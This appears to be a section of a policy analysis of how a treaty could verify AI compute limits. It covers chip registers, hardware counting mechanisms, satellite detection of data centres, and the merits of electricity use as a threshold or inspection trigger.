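Arithmetic speed is a reasonable measure for a treaty about training. It would work less well for a rule about running finished models, because running them depends more on memory bandwidth. This could matter later, because Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well.

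### Checking the count

The US order relied on owners to report honestly. Ansari points out that no government with a rule based on computing power has an independent technical way to check the figures companies report. A treaty between rivals would need several independent ways to check them.

Production records are the most promising check for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors follow each chip from the factory through packaging and installation, which looks feasible because few companies make advanced chips and their memory. Their argument is weaker for new chips made on older processes, because the treaty covers every process from 28 nanometres down and SMIC makes Huawei's processors without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. China would have to let inspectors into its factories.

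For chips sold before the rule, production and sales records may show who first bought a chip but not where it is now. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If each is equivalent to an H100, those million chips could perform about 4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days at 50% utilisation, roughly eight times the computing used to train Grok 4.

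Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. They are replying to some critics who say governments can ignore old chips because new production will soon dwarf them. Their argument holds if the aim is to keep everyone below a fixed level of computing power. A million missing chips would matter less to a government that only wanted to stay ahead of its rivals.

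The treaty would therefore first require each country to register, within 120 days, the location, type, number and connections of the chips in every cluster above the limit, with serial numbers where possible. Each country would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction. This system could cover old chips as easily as new ones, but only if their owners declared them.

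Inspection also works for old chips if inspectors know where the chips are. They can count A100s, install cameras, measure network traffic and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If doubts remain, they can insist that the owner switch the chips off.

Undeclared sites are the main weakness, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect detecting them to be the first part of enforcement to fail as limits are lowered. Satellite images can usually reveal sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more because of their large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study, in which software found every data centre above ten megawatts but missed the four smaller ones in its sample. The largest one it missed drew 3.2 megawatts, so the real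 boundary could be somewhat lower, though still far above 16 H100s. To find small clusters, a treaty would depend mostly on informants, purchase records and intelligence agencies.

### Mechanisms built into chips

A chip that recorded its own work could spare inspectors much of this effort. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and concluded that those a treaty would need most are also the least developed. Engineers have proposed three ways to count a chip's operations:

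- **Many small locks.** A designer scatters up to 10,000 security circuits across the chip, each of which uses up part of an allowance as the chip works. On an H100, these would take about 0.5% of the transistors. A chip whose allowance ran out would need a new licence to continue.
- **A guard processor.** A separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure checks all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. It is easier to protect than thousands of scattered circuits, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
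- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its operations and data transfers to help programmers find faults. Adapting these counters would be cheapest, but Ansari considers them the least secure option because the chip's built-in software (firmware) can reach them.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter service. The total is five and a half to eight years. The small locks require a new chip design, so owners could not add them to an A100 or any other chip already sold. A firmware update might reach some existing chips, but Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could decline to install it.

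Koopmanschap and Barten suggest monitoring old chips from the outside, by measuring their power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software can already recognise AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in those tests cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who disguise their work.

Cloud companies' billing records are easier to use because they already show which chips a customer rented and for how long. But they do not cover companies that own their chips, and one provider's records do not show what a customer rents from other providers.

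### Cost and privacy

A high threshold places almost no burden on ordinary companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its 2024 rule to affect at most 15 companies, all of them large, and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if all 15 had to report. The government would have kept their answers confidential.

MIRI's limit would affect far more people, though few individuals would exceed it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 H100s equal 48 to 160 PCs. A university department, a film studio or even a large gaming café might have that many in one building. Negotiators would have to write exemptions carefully, because the treaty's definition of an AI chip can include hardware designed for other purposes, and machines in the same place count together even without a fast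 network joining them.

Businesses that use AI would face costs even if they never trained a model. Under the treaty, countries are to avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers in monitored facilities, so that the facilities are easier to inspect. A bank that runs AI beside its customer database might have to separate the two. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would impose costs on industry, but argue that companies could keep using existing AI models and that officials could authorise safe projects, for instance in medicine or self-driving cars. They also suggest that the US government could compensate owners whose chips it took.

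Inspectors would also see valuable secrets, because a developer would have to submit its code and data for review before any training run above 10^22 operations. The treaty would limit this access by keeping logs, allowing review at the developer's site and forbidding inspectors to remove storage devices. These safeguards make copying harder, but the inspectors, who would represent the developer's main foreign competitor, could still remember good ideas.

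Critics also fear that a government could use a chip register and its lists of researchers to control its own citizens. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave as few as one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That answer will persuade only those who also think someone may soon build it. Their comparison with nuclear inspections is more widely convincing because governments already accept those intrusive checks. But the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors only about 700 declared facilities, and a limit of 16 H100s would cover many more sites unless countries first moved their chips into a few large ones.

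### Better algorithms

Even a perfect count of chips measures only part of what a developer can do. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability each year to a third of the previous year's amount. An A100 has about a third of an H100's speed, so after one year of such progress, a cluster of A100s could train a model as capable as one the same number of H100s could have trained the year before.

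To keep the same capability out of reach, a treaty would have to lower its limit by the same proportion. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. After four years it would be 0.2 of an H100, within the range of a single consumer PC. The US threshold of 10^20 operations per second started much higher, but at this rate it would fall to MIRI's initial limit in eight years.

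Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the computing power needed 7.2-fold, which equals about two years of progress at the average rate. A regulator could anticipate steady progress and lower the limit in time, but might not notice a sudden improvement until someone had used it.

MIRI proposes restricting research as well. The treaty would prohibit work on more capable general AI and limit larger training runs to approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But governments would have to monitor what people study and discuss, which is harder to verify than the number of chips in a building. Barnett and Scher support a halt but list as an open question which computing power governments would need to monitor.

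The objection is much weaker against rules meant to preserve a lead. If two countries both learn a method that cuts computing needs to a third, the country with ten times as many chips can still do ten times as much, though the other will reach any given capability sooner than it would have without the method. A treaty meant to keep a capability from everyone cannot rely on a lead. It would have to slow research on algorithms or keep lowering its computing limit until inspectors could no longer enforce it.

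## Electricity use as the measure

To count chips, inspectors have to enter a building or trust its owner. Electricity use leaves traces outside the building, such as substations and cooling towers, and chips from every manufacturer add to it. A developer who compensates for poor chips by using more of them also needs more power, so that cluster would reach a power threshold at a lower total speed than a cluster of modern chips would.

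### From megawatts to operations

Three quantities determine a cluster's useful speed:

useful speed = electrical power × performance per watt × utilisation

Without utilisation, the formula gives peak speed, which the 2023 US reporting order used for its threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists the power draw of a CloudMatrix 384 as 559 kilowatts, including networking and storage, and the power draw of an NVL72 as 145 kilowatts. In BF16, the CloudMatrix performs 0.54 trillion operations per second for each watt (300 petaflop/s divided by 559 kilowatts) and the NVL72 performs 1.24 trillion (180 petaflop/s divided by 145 kilowatts). The NVL72 is 2.3 times as efficient by this calculation, slightly below the 2.5 times that Patel and colleagues estimated.

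The table applies these figures to a cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second.

| | NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 556 | 333 |
| Power for computing equipment | 81 megawatts | 186 megawatts |
| Power for the whole site | 97–113 megawatts | 224–261 megawatts |
| Energy to perform 10^26 operations | 56 gigawatt-hours | 129 gigawatt-hours |

The range for the whole site comes from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centres. It assumes that a site's peak power is 1.2 times that of its computing equipment if a company such as Google or Amazon runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. The last row leaves out cooling and assumes 40% utilisation, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* does.

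A threshold of 100 megawatts for computing equipment would cover a CloudMatrix cluster at 5.4 × 10^19 operations per second, but an NVL72 cluster only at 1.24 × 10^20, so it would limit the less efficient hardware at a lower computing speed. Controls based on individual chips can have the opposite effect, because they don't cover slow chips such as Nvidia's P100. A power threshold also measures a site's total electricity use, unlike the power-dissipation measure that the Commerce Department's advisers rejected in 2000.

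Estimates for real sites show a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 946 megawatts for 1.11 million H100-equivalents in August 2026, or 0.85 kilowatts each. In the same month, Huawei's site at Horinger needed 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* implies 1.8 kilowatts for another site in Inner Mongolia, which probably uses Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI works out the Chinese sites' computing power partly from their electricity supply and the efficiency of the chips it thinks they contain, so the Chinese figures are not independent measurements.

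A power limit does not restrict how long a training run lasts. At the table's rate, NVL72s drawing only 6.4 megawatts could perform 10^26 operations in a year. To restrict the total computing used for one model, a regulator would have to limit energy use, measured in megawatt-hours, and know how much of a site's energy went into that model.

### How quickly a limit goes out of date

A fixed limit in megawatts allows more computing whenever a more efficient chip comes out. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* measured the efficiency of 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. It divided each system's peak 16-bit speed by the peak power of its data centre, including cooling, and found that this ratio grew by a factor of 1.34 a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43). At that rate, the computing power allowed under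 a fixed limit doubles in 2.4 years (ln 2 / ln 1.34), with a range of 1.9 to 3.1 years across the confidence interval.

Newer data suggest a slightly faster pace. Since mid-2024, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months. Together these imply that computing power per watt at the leading sites rises about 43% a year, doubling in just under two years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found almost the same rate for individual chips. But the comparison is rough, because the site records use 8-bit speed and Epoch AI often infers computing power from electrical power.

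A regulator could lower the limit by about a quarter each year as chips improve. The table starts from the NVL72 and assumes the best chips improve by the study's factor of 1.34 a year.

| Years after the NVL72 | Limit that holds the best chips to 10^20 operations per second | Fastest CloudMatrix cluster under that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 megawatts | 4.3 × 10^19 |
| 2 | 45 megawatts | 2.4 × 10^19 |
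| 5 | 19 megawatts | 1.0 × 10^19 |

After five years, the owner of old chips could have only a tenth as much computing power as a competitor with new ones. A government trying to hold back a rival that has poor chips might welcome this gap. But the gap would be a serious obstacle to a treaty between the United States and China, because China would be agreeing to a much lower limit on computing power than the United States.

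The gap could also widen because Chinese chips do not improve at the same rate as Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Horinger to add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts between the end of 2026 and early 2028, when a building for Huawei's Ascend 950s opens. That is 3.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 at the site now. The new building may do better than this projection, but a schedule based on Nvidia's progress would be a poor guide to Huawei's.

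Software also changes how much AI work a site can do with the same amount of electricity. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy used for each AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. More efficient chips explain only a small part of that fall. At that rate, a site with constant power could answer ten times as many simple queries a year later, although users are also moving to tasks that take far more energy.

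### What outsiders can observe

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The cooling equipment gives the best estimate of power from images alone, because almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter. They then estimate what each unit can remove, using a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of products:

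power for computing = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit for the building corresponds to about 212 megawatts.

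Most estimates are less accurate than that. Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its figures for computing equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 100 megawatts, the true value is therefore usually between 71 and 140. If the analysts also do not know which chips the site contains, its computing power could be anywhere from 3.8 × 10^19 operations per second (71 megawatts of CloudMatrix systems) to 1.7 × 10^20 (140 megawatts of NVL72s).

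Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some of Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips.

Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Images taken over several months also show when a site starts operating. At Horinger, coloured streaks in a satellite image showed that the fans on one building's cooling towers were spinning, which helped the analysts conclude that the building was operating.

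The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that satellite images can show when a company's announcement is wrong. In April 2025, Khazna, a data-centre builder, reported that the steel structures of its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. Images from that month show that workers had not finished the foundations. The Federation is more cautious about using images to find unknown sites, because the buildings can look too ordinary to identify without a tip about where to look. Clouds can also block the view, and a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds or thousands of dollars.

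### Records that already exist

Governments and utilities already collect much of the information a power-based rule would need, for reasons unrelated to AI. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists each generator and its capacity. Their total capacity often indicates the site's peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly install too little backup to run at full power.

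Utilities know even more. In May 2025, the Memphis utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts for its first Colossus site and had asked for another 150. The Federation compared this with satellite images, which showed a new substation about the same size as an existing one with a planned capacity of 150 megawatts. An analyst could therefore have estimated the second request from the images.

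Some governments already base rules on electricity demand. European Union law requires operators of larger data centres to report their energy use, and Texas imposes special conditions on very large new customers of its grid. Officials wrote these rules to save energy and keep the grid stable, but the rules show that reporting by electrical capacity is practical. An AI regulator could use the same reports and add questions about chips. Permits are public in some countries but not in others, which makes China's records harder to use from abroad.

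### What power cannot show

High electricity use does not prove that a site does AI work. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses also draw around ten megawatts day and night. Cryptocurrency mines are especially easy to confuse with AI sites because they are also buildings full of processors that draw steady power. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Their average of 75 megawatts is close to the 81 megawatts that a 10^20 cluster of NVL72s needs.

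Smaller AI sites are harder to tell apart from other users of electricity. A one-megawatt load could be a hotel or a cold-storage warehouse, and millions of American businesses draw power in the same range as a 100-kilowatt AI site. The 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty draw only about 20 kilowatts at the servers.

A site's total power use also does not show whether it is training a model or serving customers. The software Ansari describes for recognising training needs detailed measurements of power and network traffic, which a monthly electricity bill does not contain. Even a site that trains models all year may not be producing a frontier model. Epoch AI found that companies use many times as much computing power on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs.

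Power use is also an imperfect measure because a site does not always correspond to one cluster. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about ten kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, even if no network joins them, so a site with high power use may contain several separate clusters. Colossus 2, for example, is used by Anthropic, Cursor and its owner, SpaceX. Conversely, ten sites of about eight megawatts each could together hold enough NVL72s for 10^20 operations per second and train one model using a method such as DiLoCo. With CloudMatrix systems, the same speed would take about 23 sites of that size. Inefficient chips therefore make it harder, but not impossible, to stay below a power threshold by scattering a cluster across sites.

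On-site generation makes utility records less reliable. SpaceX's AI business, xAI, powers its Memphis data centres partly with gas turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, and told a court that the data centres "cannot currently function" without them. When campaign groups sued over the turbines in April 2026, they believed there were 33. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. The utility's meter would have missed the electricity from all of them, but anyone with a good satellite image could see that the site generated its own power.

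Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid power a relatively easy way to avoid detection through electricity records. Getting those records also requires a utility's cooperation, which a hostile government can block, whereas satellite imaging requires no permission. The two methods work best together, because electricity records can reveal unusual demand at a building that looks ordinary from above, and satellite images can show turbines or cooling towers at a site with a modest grid connection.

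### An inspection trigger or a legal limit

The best argument for a legal limit is that a site's electrical power caps its computing power. With chips no more efficient than the NVL72's, a one-megawatt site cannot exceed about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second in BF16, whatever its owner declares. Officials can therefore rule out a large cluster at a low-power site without entering it, but they cannot confirm from power alone that a high-power site has one.

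A legal limit on electricity use would have to exempt smelters and cryptocurrency mines, and officials could safely grant an exemption only after checking what was inside the site. Operators near the limit could dispute any estimate made from satellite images, since an error by a factor of 1.4 could put them on either side of it. The law would also have to specify where to measure power. If it counted the whole site's power, an operator who improved cooling enough to cut the ratio of total to computing power from 1.4 to 1.2 could run 17% more chips under the same limit.

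These weaknesses matter much less if crossing the threshold leads only to an inspection. A false alarm then means an unnecessary visit to a site such as a paper mill, and inspectors who find AI chips can count them and apply a limit on computing power. Regulators can also set the threshold low to allow for error. To find sites that really use 81 megawatts for computing, they could inspect every site with an estimate of 58 megawatts or more. If Epoch AI's errors fall equally above and below the true figure, this would catch about nine in ten such sites among those it had assessed.

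Inspecting every site that draws more than ten megawatts looks manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, which is probably too low, and inspectors would also have to check some factories and mines. At 100 kilowatts, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, not counting other businesses with similar demand. Electricity use is therefore a reasonable trigger for inspecting clusters near the old US reporting threshold, but it is almost useless for finding 16 hidden H100s.

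A low trigger would also take longer to go out of date. If the energy efficiency of the best chips improves by a factor of 1.34 to 1.43 a year, a 10^20 cluster that needed 81 megawatts with NVL72s would take about six to seven years to fall below ten megawatts. A cluster of the same speed built from CloudMatrix systems would still need 186 megawatts.
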